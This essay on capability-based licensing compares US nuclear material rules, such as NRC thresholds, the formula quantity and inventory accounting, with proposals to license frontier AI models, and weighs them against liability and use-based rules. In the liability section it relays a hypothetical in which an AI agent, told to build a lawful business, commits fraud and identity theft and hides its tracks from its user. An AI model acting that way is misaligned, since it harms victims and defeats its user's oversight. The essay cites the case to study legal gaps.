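# Capability-Based Licensing: Rules Triggered by Holding a Dangerous Capacity

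## What it means to license a capacity

Capability-based licensing requires people to get official permission to hold, make or control something because of what it can do, before anyone has misused it. In the United States, for example, a person who keeps plutonium without a licence breaks the law just by having it, however well they guard it and whatever they intend. A kitchen knife, by contrast, needs no licence, and its owner breaks the law only by misusing it. Governments apply capability-based licensing with varying strictness to dangerous pathogens, explosives and encryption software, and since 2023 researchers and legislators have argued over whether to apply it to the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

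The eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Special Nuclear Material*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, contains the American rules on plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, which it calls "special nuclear material". Apart from a few exempt parties, such as the Department of Defense, anyone who acquires, possesses, uses or transfers this material needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator of civilian nuclear activity. This is a possession trigger, meaning that holding, making or controlling a listed capacity is enough to bring legal duties into force. A harm-triggered rule applies once damage or misuse has occurred, as when an injured person sues or a prosecutor charges someone with a stabbing.

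Licensing depends more on control than on ownership. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules let anyone hold legal title to any quantity of special nuclear material without applying to the agency, but ownership alone gives no right to take delivery. An investor can therefore lawfully own a tonne of enriched uranium held in someone else's licensed plant.

Lawyers often call the two approaches *ex ante* (before the event) and *ex post* (after it). Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, class licensing and pre-release testing as mainly preventive, and duties to report incidents or take down content as mainly responsive. They class civil liability as both, because it compensates victims afterwards and the prospect of paying makes firms careful beforehand. Which approach works better depends a good deal on whether the harm is reversible.

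A possession trigger does not have to lead to a licence either. A legislature can require everyone who holds a capacity to meet a safety standard, and fine those who fail, without making them seek permission. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, distinguishes a supervisory authority, which enforces standards by penalising breaches after the fact, from a licensing authority, which must approve an activity before it starts.

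### From registration to prohibition

A legislature can attach four kinds of duty to possession, each stricter than the last. Registration requires the holder to tell the authority that they have the capacity, but not to wait for approval. Notification requires the holder to announce a particular act, such as a shipment, in advance, and the holder may go ahead unless the authority steps in. Under a licensing rule, the activity is unlawful until the authority permits it. Under a prohibition, no official can permit it.

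*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) is the standard legal analysis of the upper part of this ladder. It defines a permit as an agency's discretionary grant of permission, under a statute and subject to judicial review, to do something the statute would otherwise forbid. Permits fall between exemption and prohibition, and they come in two kinds. For a general permit, the agency studies a whole class of activity once, writes the terms into a regulation, and lets everyone who fits the class proceed until it withdraws approval. For a specific permit, the applicant submits a dossier, the agency assesses it and may negotiate terms, and the activity remains illegal until the agency issues an order in that applicant's name. Biber and Ruhl also describe an intermediate notice-of-intent system, equivalent to notification, in which the applicant informs the agency and goes ahead unless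 the agency objects.

The NRC uses most of this range for a single class of material. A laboratory that already holds a specific NRC licence may keep small plutonium sources for calibrating radiation detectors under a general licence, without applying again, if it holds no more than 5 microcuries in one place, labels the sources and stores them in a closed container. A carrier whose foreign nuclear cargo will stop at a US port also has a general licence, but must get written notice to the NRC at least ten days before transport begins. Anyone who wants to make reactor fuel needs a specific licence, and no licensee may use the material to build an atomic weapon.

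The NRC calls the carrier's duty a licence, but it works as a notification. US law adds to the confusion. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), the general statute on how US agencies act, defines "license" broadly enough to include permits, approvals, registrations and even statutory exemptions. Writers on AI policy tend to draw finer distinctions. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), for example, treats disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as separate tools. It is more reliable to ask whether the holder must wait for an answer and whether an official can refuse than to go by the name. By that test, a "registration" that takes effect only when an agency accepts it is a licence.

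### The parts of a licensing regime

Rules for licensing a capacity must specify what they cover, where duties begin, whom the authority vets, what conditions the licence holder must meet, how inspectors check compliance, what the penalty is for a breach, and when the authority may suspend the licence. The eCFR text specifies all of these for nuclear material.

Coverage starts with a short list of substances, and the NRC can add others by its own determination, without a new Act of Congress. The next element is the threshold, the amount or level above which duties apply. For plutonium, the threshold for needing some kind of licence is effectively zero, and higher thresholds add further duties. A licensee with more than 450 grams of plutonium must generally run alarms that detect an accidental chain reaction. An applicant for more than 500 grams must generally also submit a plan for guarding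 the material.

Regulators can seldom measure danger itself, so they measure a proxy: something easy to measure that stands in for the capability of concern. Mass is a poor proxy for uranium, since a large quantity at low enrichment may matter less than a small quantity at high enrichment. (Enrichment is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.) The NRC corrects for this with a unit called the effective kilogram. At enrichments of 1 per cent or more, it equals the weight of the uranium in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment:

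effective kilograms = weight × (enrichment)²

Ten kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent count as 10 × 0.2² = 0.4 effective kilograms, while ten kilograms enriched to 90 per cent count as 8.1. Only the second lot exceeds one effective kilogram, the threshold above which most licences must require the holder to follow an approved programme of measurement and accounting.

The NRC vets both the applicant and the planned work. An individual gives their age, citizenship and three personal references, while a company names its principal officers and reports any foreign control that it knows of. The NRC must then find that the applicant has the training and experience for the work, and that the equipment and procedures will protect health and property. It must refuse any licence that would be "inimical to the common defense and security", even if the application is complete.

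After receiving a licence, the holder must keep meeting its conditions. Under eCFR's *Authorized use of special nuclear material*, licensees must confine the material to the places and purposes named in their licence. They need the NRC's written consent to transfer the licence and its prior approval to weaken their security plan. The NRC can also require records, reports and access for inspectors. Nobody may start a uranium enrichment plant until inspectors have verified that the builder followed the licence.

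The penalties require no injury. The NRC can seek a court order to stop a violation before it happens, and can ask for civil penalties afterwards. A wilful breach of the licensing requirement carries a maximum of ten years in prison, according to the official statutory text in govinfo's *Violation of specific sections*. The offence does not require intent to injure the United States or to give an advantage to a foreign nation, but OpenJurist's *42 USC 2272*, which reproduces more of the provision, shows that such intent raises the maximum to life.

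Grounds for suspension or revocation include a false statement in the application, a breach of the licence terms, and the discovery of facts that would have justified refusing the licence. The NRC must normally first notify the licensee in writing and allow time to fix the problem, unless the breach was wilful or public safety requires faster action. Once it has suspended or revoked a licence, it may immediately take back all the material, a power that is very important to the comparison with AI.

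Licences also differ in what they attach to:

- Persons: a bank in the European Union needs authorisation to operate, and its supervisor can revoke it.
- Materials: a laboratory needs a licence to hold plutonium.
- Facilities: a company needs a licence to build and run a uranium enrichment plant, and the NRC must hold a hearing before it grants one.
- Products: a drug maker needs approval before it sells a new medicine.
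- Exports: a chip maker needs permission to send certain advanced chips to China, under US controls that date from October 2022.

One business may need several of these licenses at once. An enrichment company, for example, must meet requirements for its plant, the uranium inside it and the fitness of its staff.

### Terms for AI models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* uses the term more narrowly, for a highly capable model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A model that was dangerous when it led the field stays dangerous after others overtake it, so it can still meet the second definition when it no longer meets the first.

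Developers train such a model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its answers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP) and written as a power of ten. 10^25 FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations, and 10^26 is ten times as many. Training compute is an obvious candidate for a proxy because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but specialists dispute how well it tracks danger and what else a threshold might use.

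Model weights are the numbers that training produces. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. They are stored as a large file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model has published that file for anyone to download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers use the model by sending requests over the internet.

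A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something severely harmful or help a person do it, such as writing code that breaks into a computer through an unknown flaw. It measures the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but nobody can run it until at least an early version of the model exists. Open weights complicate the test further because anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little more on examples of their own choosing, to remove safeguards or add skills. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore argues that evaluators should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could make it do, rather than by how it behaves on the day of release. Plutonium does not raise this problem, because the amount in a sealed container stays the same however skilled its holder is.

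### Product, output and file

An AI model does not fit neatly into any one category of existing licensing law. It is a product, because firms sell access to it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) refers to AI systems as products subject to no-fault liability, which makes a supplier pay for damage even if the supplier was not careless. A model is also the output of a facility, since training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips. It is also a file, and *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

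Each description suggests a different licence, and each leaves a gap. If the model is a product, the developer would naturally need permission to release it, as with a medicine. But *Frontier AI Regulation* notes that thieves could take the weights before release, which is one reason to consider licensing development as well as wide deployment. A development licence would treat the developer more like the operator of an enrichment plant, but it would not cover people who later obtain a copy. A rule on possessing the weights would cover them too, but it would then apply to anyone with a copy on a hard drive, and that group can grow quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the file on several websites in breach of Meta's terms.

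Export law has had to control the same object in different forms. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes how US controls began with chips and chipmaking equipment, then extended for the first time to the weights of the most advanced closed models under a framework of January 2025. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that such controls work reasonably well when the controlled object is material and traceable. Chips meet both conditions, but a file of model weights is at best comparably controllable while it stays on a monitored server.

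Under American constitutional law, licensing a capacity might also be described as licensing speech, since software and its output can count as speech. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the First Amendment may give model algorithms or outputs some protection but does not rule out regulation. Licensing AI would also be difficult in practice. The NRC has had decades to develop as an agency and set its criteria, but *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), warns that an AI licensing regime would need a dedicated agency and clear criteria for eligibility or testing, which could take months or years to set up.

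Licensing plutonium and licensing model weights differ most when a licence ends. The NRC can send people to collect plutonium, weigh what they bring back and compare it with the licensee's records. *The Closing Window* points out that nobody yet knows how to verify that a developer has deleted its model weights, so a regulator that ordered a developer to hand them over or destroy them could not be sure that no copy remained. For a catastrophically dangerous model, the paper proposes continuing to monitor the developer afterwards for signs that someone is running the model or trying to move the weights elsewhere.

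## Possession or harm: when each kind of rule works better

Licensing AI models would be hard to administer, so a legislature might prefer to leave developers free to build what they like and make them pay for any damage. The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, set out the standard comparison between the two approaches. By liability he means a harm-triggered rule under which victims sue for compensation. By safety regulation he means direct control of behaviour before an accident, and licensing is a strict form of it. He identified four factors that decide between them:

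- whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk
- whether the party could pay in full for the harm
- whether the party might escape being sued
- what each system costs to run

Shavell concluded that existing law broadly follows these factors. Liability mostly governs ordinary accidents between private parties, while legislatures directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment.

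### Who knows the risk

A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the first three factors into a short formula. A party spends an amount x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would do harm h, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × h

A party that faces only liability minimises something smaller:

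x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the probability that victims sue after an accident, and y is the value of the party's assets. The term min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because the party can't pay more than it has. If victims always sue and the party can always pay, the two expressions are equal, and the party takes the right amount of care without any official telling it to.

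In Shavell's model, the regulator knows the average harm that parties might cause but not the harm each one might cause, so it must set a single standard. That standard is too strict for parties that pose less risk than average and too lax for those that pose more. Regulation still works better than liability if the parties' assets or their chance of being sued are low enough, or if the parties are so alike that one standard suits them all.

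An AI licence need not be this crude, because few companies build frontier models and an agency that issues specific permits examines each applicant separately. The agency would still depend heavily on what the developer showed it. Governments may also know things that developers do not. In an extension of the model, each party knows its own circumstances, while the regulator knows a common factor that affects the danger for everyone. An AI developer would know most about its own security, but an intelligence service might know that a foreign state was trying to steal model weights. Developers who underestimated that threat would take too little care even if they could pay for the consequences, and a regulator could correct the mistake.

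### A firm that cannot pay

Suppose a firm worth $50 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 trillion × 0.001, or $1 billion a year. But the firm can lose no more than its $50 billion, so its expected liability is $50 billion × 0.001, or $50 million a year. Shavell (2008) calls this the judgment-proof problem in *Liability for Accidents* and notes that individuals and firms often cause harm that far exceeds their assets.

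To see the effect on safety spending, suppose also that each $100 million spent a year halves the chance of the disaster. All sums in the table are in millions of dollars a year.

| Spending on care | Chance of disaster | Care plus expected harm (cost to society) | Care plus expected liability (cost to the firm) |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 600 | 125 |
| 200 | 1 in 4,000 | 450 | 212.5 |
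| 300 | 1 in 8,000 | 425 | 306.3 |
| 400 | 1 in 16,000 | 462.5 | 403.1 |

The firm does best by spending nothing, even though spending $300 million would be best for society. Even the first $100 million, which would reduce expected harm to the public by $500 million, would save the firm only $25 million. These numbers are invented, but expected harm would be twenty times expected liability however likely the disaster is, because the gap depends only on the ratio of harm to the firm's assets.

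Switching to a negligence rule would not help. The table assumes strict liability, but under negligence an injurer pays only if they took less care than the courts require. If a court required $300 million of care, the firm would find it cheaper to be negligent and accept an expected liability of $50 million. Higher damages would not help either. Shavell explains that when some injurers escape judgment, courts can restore the incentive by multiplying damages by 1/q, where q is the probability that an injurer is held liable. If half escape, the rest pay double. But a firm that goes bankrupt at $50 billion loses nothing more when a court awards $2 trillion instead of $1 trillion.

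A tax on the risk would avoid this difficulty, since the firm could afford $1 billion a year for the expected harm even though it could never pay $1 trillion at once. But the tax authority would have to know the probability of the disaster, which courts do not need to know to award damages. Another remedy Shavell lists is to require minimum assets of anyone who takes up the activity. For a trillion-dollar harm, this would exclude all but the very largest companies and so invite the criticism that licences protect incumbents.

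Compulsory insurance could close some of the gap. Suppose the firm had to insure against the whole trillion, and its insurers could see how much care it took. A fair premium would be $1 billion a year if the firm took no precautions and $125 million if it spent $300 million on them. The firm would then face the same costs as society and would choose to spend the $300 million. If the disaster happened anyway, the insurers would compensate the victims.

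If the insurers could not observe the firm's precautions, the premium would be the same whatever the firm did, and the firm would again have no financial reason to spend on safety, though it might give up the activity if it could not earn enough to cover the premium. Insurers also have limited assets. If they covered only $100 billion, the firm's premium and its own expected liability would together start at $150 million. The first $100 million of precautions would reduce that total by only $75 million, so the firm would still spend nothing on them. Nuclear operators in the United States must carry insurance only up to a limit. Payouts also cannot reverse deaths, and insurers have no record of trillion-dollar AI accidents from which to calculate a premium.

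### Escaping suit, and the cost of enforcement

Even a firm that can pay for the harm it causes may never be held liable. Shavell's 1983 paper gives health and environmental risks as examples, because victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or may each suffer too little to be worth a lawsuit. AI harms could also be hard to trace. If a criminal used an open-weight model to write malicious software, investigators might never learn which model it was. If victims could trace the disaster to the firm only half the time, the firm's expected liability would fall from $50 million to $25 million.

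Liability tends to cost less to run than regulation. Shavell (2012) cites estimates that lawsuits consume a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. But as he explains in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, lawsuits arise only after harm, whereas officials ordinarily check compliance with regulations whether or not anyone has been harmed.

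*Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a chapter from the National Academies Press, therefore favours the tort system (civil lawsuits for injury) for very unlikely events, and regulation where companies are too poor to pay damages. A trillion-dollar AI disaster might be both very unlikely and more than the company could pay for. In that case, the size of the harm matters more than its rarity. In the example, $300 million of precautions would reduce expected harm by $875 million, a net gain of $575 million a year. A licensing system that secured those precautions would be worthwhile even if it cost up to $575 million a year for that one firm. If the possible harm were $1 billion instead of $1 trillion, even a single inspector might cost more than the harm prevented.

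A legislature can also combine regulation with liability, so that everyone must meet a minimum standard and pay for any harm they still cause. In Shavell's model, this generally works better than either alone. The standard can be lower than under regulation alone, because fear of liability leads the riskier parties to exceed it. This advantage disappears when liability provides too weak an incentive, as it does for the firm in the example. Liability would still encourage that firm to prevent smaller accidents that it could pay for.

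### Who has to prove what

Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty, breached it and so caused them damage. In *The case for AI liability*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2025) gives an example of how hard this could be. A user tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to start a profitable internet business. The agent works out that the easiest way is to send fraudulent emails and steal people's identities, and it covers its tracks so well that even a careful user would not notice or prevent the crimes. Under current Rhode Island law, the victims would have to prove that the developer had failed to take a specific precaution that would have stopped the theft, which they might be unable to do.

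A licence puts the burden of proof on the applicant. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose a version called "unlawfulness by default", under which certain developers would have to show in advance that their systems were not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate. These criteria concern fairness more than catastrophe, but a regulator could apply the same method to dangerous capabilities.

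The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, a plaintiff who claims that it is will lose the case, and a developer who claims that it is safe will not get a licence. Licensing therefore keeps some dangerous models off the market, but also some harmless ones. This is easier to justify if a wrong approval could do irreversible damage, and harder if the delay withholds something valuable, such as a tool for finding new medicines. No applicant can prove that a model is free of every danger, so the statute or the agency would have to specify which tests are enough.

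### Punishing people who have harmed no one

Possession rules penalise people who have hurt nobody, many of whom never would have. The legal scholar Markus Dubber makes this objection in *Policing Possession* (2001), drawing on the American experience with drugs and guns. He counted at least 153 possession offences in New York, and they accounted for one in five of the prison and jail sentences imposed there in 1998. Police across the United States made more than 1.2 million arrests that year for drug possession alone.

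Dubber understands crime as a serious violation of another person's rights, but a possession offence lets the state act when there is only a threat of such a violation. He calls this policing threats rather than punishing persons, and compares it to regulating hazardous waste. He also objects to the power it gives the police. Possession is easy to detect and prove, and he thinks it has replaced vagrancy as the preferred charge for rounding up people the authorities consider undesirable, with far heavier penalties. A possession charge can even take the place of a charge for a crime that has victims. Charles Apprendi, for example, fired rifle shots into the home of a Black family in New Jersey, and the court sentenced him on three counts of possession.

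Courts have done little to restrain such laws. Capers and Bellin, two American law professors, describe a forgotten period when litigants and judges briefly resisted the idea that a state could criminalize drug possession. They argue that the judiciary, including the Supreme Court, later eagerly supported the war on drugs.

Dubber's comparison with hazardous waste also suggests a reply, since treating a drum of chemicals as a hazard is much less objectionable than treating a person as one. A licence for frontier models would mostly apply to companies that have lawyers and could seek permission before starting work, whereas a heroin user had nowhere to apply.

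This reply is weaker if the rule covers possession of model weights. After a leak like that of Meta's LLaMA, hobbyists could hold a listed file without knowing that the law covered it, and prosecutors could pick whom to charge. Legislators could reduce this danger by setting the threshold high and reserving criminal penalties for wilful breaches, as US nuclear law does with its ten-year sentence, but some careless holders would then go unpunished.

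### Liability and private governance

Weil supports liability because experts disagree about the dangers of AI. Some expect a catastrophe soon, and others consider such fears overblown. An agency that approves models has to decide which risks are acceptable before they agree, so it may be far too lax or far too strict. Courts can wait for an injury and set damages to match, so developers will pay little if AI proves safe. Weil adds that developers know their own systems best, and that liability gives them a reason to keep looking for improvements, whereas a firm that has won approval has little reason to do more than the approval required.

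Weil prefers strict liability because negligence cases examine too little of what a defendant did. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. Weil expects courts to check similarly whether an AI company followed established safety practices, without considering whether it should have built that kind of system at all. Shavell's analysis supports him. A party that can avoid liability by taking due care ignores the risk that remains, and so does too much of the activity. Strict liability corrects this if the party can pay, and a licensing authority can correct it by refusing permission.

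Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would apply strict liability in a narrow set of cases. A developer would be liable if its AI system did something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it, and neither the user nor any firm that had modified the system intended the act or could reasonably have foreseen it. The victims of the identity-stealing agent could then sue its developer.

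Although a court can wait for the harm, a developer has to choose its precautions beforehand, using its own estimate of the danger. Liability therefore settles the disagreement over risk less fully than Weil suggests. If the firm in the example believed the chance of disaster was 1 in 100,000, it would expect to lose only $500,000 a year. So the developers who were least worried would take the fewest precautions, even if they were wrong. Weil's point about approval is fair for a product that an agency examines once, but it is weaker against a licence that has continuing conditions and can be revoked.

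Weil's article also does not explain how liability would deter a firm from causing more damage than it could pay for. His earlier article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposes punitive damages in smaller cases where the same behaviour risked a catastrophe, so that the firm pays while it is still solvent. This would help if smaller accidents came before a disaster, but not if the first accident were also the largest.

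Advocates of private governance agree that governments may know too little about AI, but they do not want to leave the matter to the courts. Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), proposes that government authorise private bodies to certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), would instead require AI firms to buy oversight from private regulators, which the government would license and hold to outcomes it sets. Private bodies could pay enough to recruit scarce specialists and revise a standard faster than an agency can revise a regulation.

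However, firms that choose their own regulator may choose a lenient one. The government can withdraw a private regulator's licence, but only if officials understand enough about AI to recognise poor oversight, and the scheme exists partly because they may lack that understanding. Ball's version also protects certified firms from suit, which in Shavell's terms reduces q to zero for the harms covered. Certification then has to produce all the care that fear of lawsuits would otherwise have produced. The protection is also worth least to firms that could never pay for the worst outcome, so they would have little reason to volunteer.

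### Regulating uses

A third option is to let people build and hold any model, and restrict what they do with it. American states already have many such rules. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, over half the states ban deceptive AI-generated campaign material or require disclaimers on it, and nearly all prohibit fake intimate images of people who have not consented. Massachusetts restricts police use of facial recognition, and some cities ban their agencies from using it.

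Use-based rules can be more precise than licences. Curl and Rozenshtein view interventions as blunter the further up the supply chain they apply, and warn that restricting offensive capabilities may also degrade beneficial ones. For example, a model that can find flaws in software is as useful to people who repair the software as to those who attack it. But use-based rules can be hard to make precise. Federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California, reasoning that their broad scope could deter parody and satire.

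A use-based rule is enough only if it deters the people who might misuse a capability, or if the authorities can step in before the damage becomes irreparable. Supporters of use-based rules often argue that a capability is neutral and only its use can be good or bad. This is true of nearly everything, including plutonium, which has powered spacecraft as well as bombs, so it is not enough on its own to show that a capability needs no licence.

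Deepfakes often meet these conditions. Investigators can usually identify the campaign behind a political advertisement, and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate fakes once someone notifies them. But a person who used a model to help make a pathogen might be abroad or expect to die in the attack, and would almost certainly own far less than $50 billion. The disease might already be spreading by the time a prosecutor could show what they had used the model for.

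The argument from neutrality also assumes that somebody chooses the harmful use. In Weil's example nobody did, because the user asked for a lawful business and the agent committed the fraud. A rule that punished users for misuse would not cover this case, since the user was innocent.

Facial recognition shows how rules that respond to harm can arrive after a technology has spread. The company Clearview AI built its search tool by copying billions of images from sites such as Facebook, and by 2023 American police had run nearly a million searches with it. Clearview later agreed to a $50 million settlement over privacy claims, and several states have limited how police may use the technology, but by then the tool was in wide use. Legislators could still restrict later searches, because each one was a separate act. Restricting later uses would not be enough for a capability that could do irreversible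 harm the first time someone misused it.

Most of a frontier model's capabilities pose risks more like those of deepfakes than those of pathogens, and rules on use may be enough for them. But the same weights contain both the ordinary capabilities and the catastrophic ones, so a licence aimed at the catastrophic ones also restricts access to the rest.

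## Nuclear materials and reactors: licensing by type and quantity

Nuclear law has a similar problem, because uranium that fuels a power station can be enriched further for use in a bomb. The United States first dealt with this through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the federal government ownership of all fissile material, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 so that private companies could hold the material and build reactors under licence. The Atomic Energy Commission both issued the licences and promoted nuclear power. Critics thought these roles conflicted, and in 1974 Congress gave licensing to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

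### What needs a licence

The Act divides nuclear material into three classes, and the NRC regulates each under a separate Part of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Other Parts cover security and reactors.

| Part | What it covers | Example |
|--|--|--|
| 30 | By-product material, mostly radioactive substances made in reactors | Caesium in a machine that sterilises blood |
| 37 | Security for larger quantities of radioactive material | The same machine, if it holds enough caesium |
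| 40 | Source material: uranium and thorium that nobody has enriched | A drum of uranium concentrate |
| 50 | Reactors and certain other nuclear facilities | A power station |
| 70 | Special nuclear material: plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium | Reactor fuel |

Possession triggers the duty in each case, but the rules have to define when possession begins to require a licence. A farmer with uranium ore under a field and a miner who has dug up ore but not processed it need no licence, but a mill that turns the ore into concentrate needs one.

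National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (2026) explains that Part 30 lets anyone hold by-product material without a licence up to the limit listed for each substance, while larger amounts generally require a specific licence. On 5 October 2026 the NRC published a rule that would replace this list with a table from its labelling rules that gives the quantities at which a container needs a warning label. Some sources that now need a licence would no longer need one. The NRC believes the new values reflect risk better, though it developed them for another purpose.

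Most states license smaller quantities themselves under agreements with the NRC. eCFR's *§ 150.11 Critical mass* sets the limit at 350 grams of uranium-235, 200 grams of uranium-233 or 200 grams of plutonium, which is meant to stay below the amount that could sustain a chain reaction. For a mixture, the regulator divides each quantity by its limit and adds the fractions. A laboratory with 175 grams of uranium-235 and 100 grams of plutonium is exactly at the limit (175/350 + 100/200 = 1), so one more gram of either would require a federal licence.

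### The formula for weapons-usable material

The NRC adds duties as the quantity of special nuclear material grows. Its accounting rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, require records and reports from any licensee with one gram or more of plutonium, uranium-233 or contained uranium-235. For plutonium alone, the main steps are these:

| Plutonium held | What changes |
|--|--|
| Any amount | The holder needs some form of licence |
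| 1 gram | Reports on holdings and transfers begin |
| More than 200 grams | The NRC must license it, even in a state with an agreement |
| More than 500 grams | The material has "moderate strategic significance" (Category II) |
| 2,000 grams | The strictest security and accounting rules apply (Category I) |

A holder could stay below separate limits for each material and still have enough for a weapon in total. The NRC therefore combines them in a formula, which NRC guidance and the eCFR text both give as:

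grams = (grams of U-235) + 2.5 × (grams of U-233 + grams of plutonium)

Uranium-235 counts here only if the uranium containing it is enriched to 20 per cent or more. A result of 5,000 or higher is a "formula quantity" and puts the holder in Category I. The factor of 2.5 reflects that a bomb needs less plutonium or uranium-233 than uranium-235, so 2,000 grams of plutonium count the same as 5,000 grams of uranium-235.

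Suppose a plant holds 3,000 grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 900 grams of plutonium. Neither quantity reaches Category I alone, but plutonium is weighted by 2.5, so the combined total is 3,000 + 2.5 × 900 = 5,250, above the threshold of 5,000. Shipping out 101 grams of plutonium would reduce the total to 4,997.5 and move the plant to Category II. A Category I plant must keep armed guards able to defeat a defined hypothetical attack, so a company has good reason to stay just below the threshold. The NRC sets the threshold low enough to leave some margin. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes worldwide, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a first bomb.

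The 20 per cent cut-off is harder to defend as a measure of danger. A tonne of uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent contains 197.5 kilograms of uranium-235, but none of it counts towards the formula, and the NRC puts such material in Category II. Enriching it further would take special equipment, but much less work than starting from natural uranium. Several developers of advanced reactors plan to use uranium like this as fuel.

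### Accounting for the material

Guards can stop a raid, but an employee might carry material out a little at a time. To detect this, a licensee measures how much material it has and compares the result with its records.

The licensee starts with a measured opening inventory. It then records each receipt and each removal, including waste, and the sender and receiver of a shipment both report the amount to a national database. At the end of the period, about six months for a Category I plant, staff count and measure everything again. They then calculate:

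inventory difference = (opening inventory + receipts − removals) − closing inventory

If a plant starts with 400 kilograms of uranium-235, receives 150 and ships 130, its books show 420 kilograms. The inventory difference is 0.8 kilograms if staff find 419.2.

This shortfall may not mean that anyone has stolen anything. Scales and chemical tests are imprecise, and uranium sticks to the inside of pipes. If the measurement errors have standard deviations of 0.3 kilograms for each inventory, 0.1 for the receipts and 0.1 for the removals, and are independent of each other, the standard error of the difference is:

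√(0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.45 kilograms

The shortfall is therefore about 1.8 standard errors, and measurement error alone would produce one at least that large in about 1 inventory in 27. The NRC generally requires Category I plants to investigate when a shortfall exceeds three standard errors, which is about 1.3 kilograms here. Plant staff then recheck their measurements and search the equipment for trapped material, and the company reports to the NRC. Inspectors examine the records, watch inventories and can check the measurements themselves.

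The test is good at catching one large theft but poor at catching small ones. Taking a whole formula quantity of 5 kilograms at once would create a difference of about eleven standard errors. But a thief who took 0.5 kilograms every six months would have the same amount after five years, probably without setting off the alarm in any one period. Adding up the differences over time helps, because each closing inventory is also the next opening inventory, so its errors cancel out. Over ten periods, the standard error of the total would be only about 0.6 kilograms, so the missing 5 kilograms would stand out. However, a scale that always read slightly wrong would also produce a growing total, so inspectors would have to work out whether the cause was theft or the scale.

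Accounting is hardest at large plants. A plant that processed 5 tonnes of uranium-235 with a measurement error of 0.1 per cent could be off by 5 kilograms, as much as the quantity it most needed to protect. In 1965 a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for more than 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and investigators never determined how much had been lost in processing or whether the rest had been stolen. Accounting also works only for material that cannot be copied, so AI researchers who draw on nuclear safeguards usually compare fissile material to chips rather than model weights.

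### Undercover tests of the licensing system

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested three times whether someone with bad intentions could get around the rules for radioactive sources. Hospitals and industry use these sources. They cannot cause a nuclear explosion, but a criminal could combine them with ordinary explosives to make a "dirty bomb" that spreads contamination.

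The NRC ranks these sources on an IAEA scale from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. These categories are unrelated to Categories I and II in the weapons formula. The scale compares the amount of radioactive material in each source with the amount of the same substance that could cause severe injury if nobody controlled it. Category 3 covers one to ten times that amount, and category 2 covers ten to a thousand times. Part 37 requires extra security only for categories 1 and 2.

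In the first test, investigators posed as West Virginia businessmen. PBS News Hour's *Sting Uncovers Gaps in Government Oversight of Dirty Bomb Components* (2007) reported that they got a real NRC licence using only a post office box, a phone number and a fax machine. They then altered the licence and got suppliers to agree to sell them devices that together held a dangerous quantity of radioactive material, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security*. The NRC responded by having officials visit unfamiliar applicants before issuing a licence.

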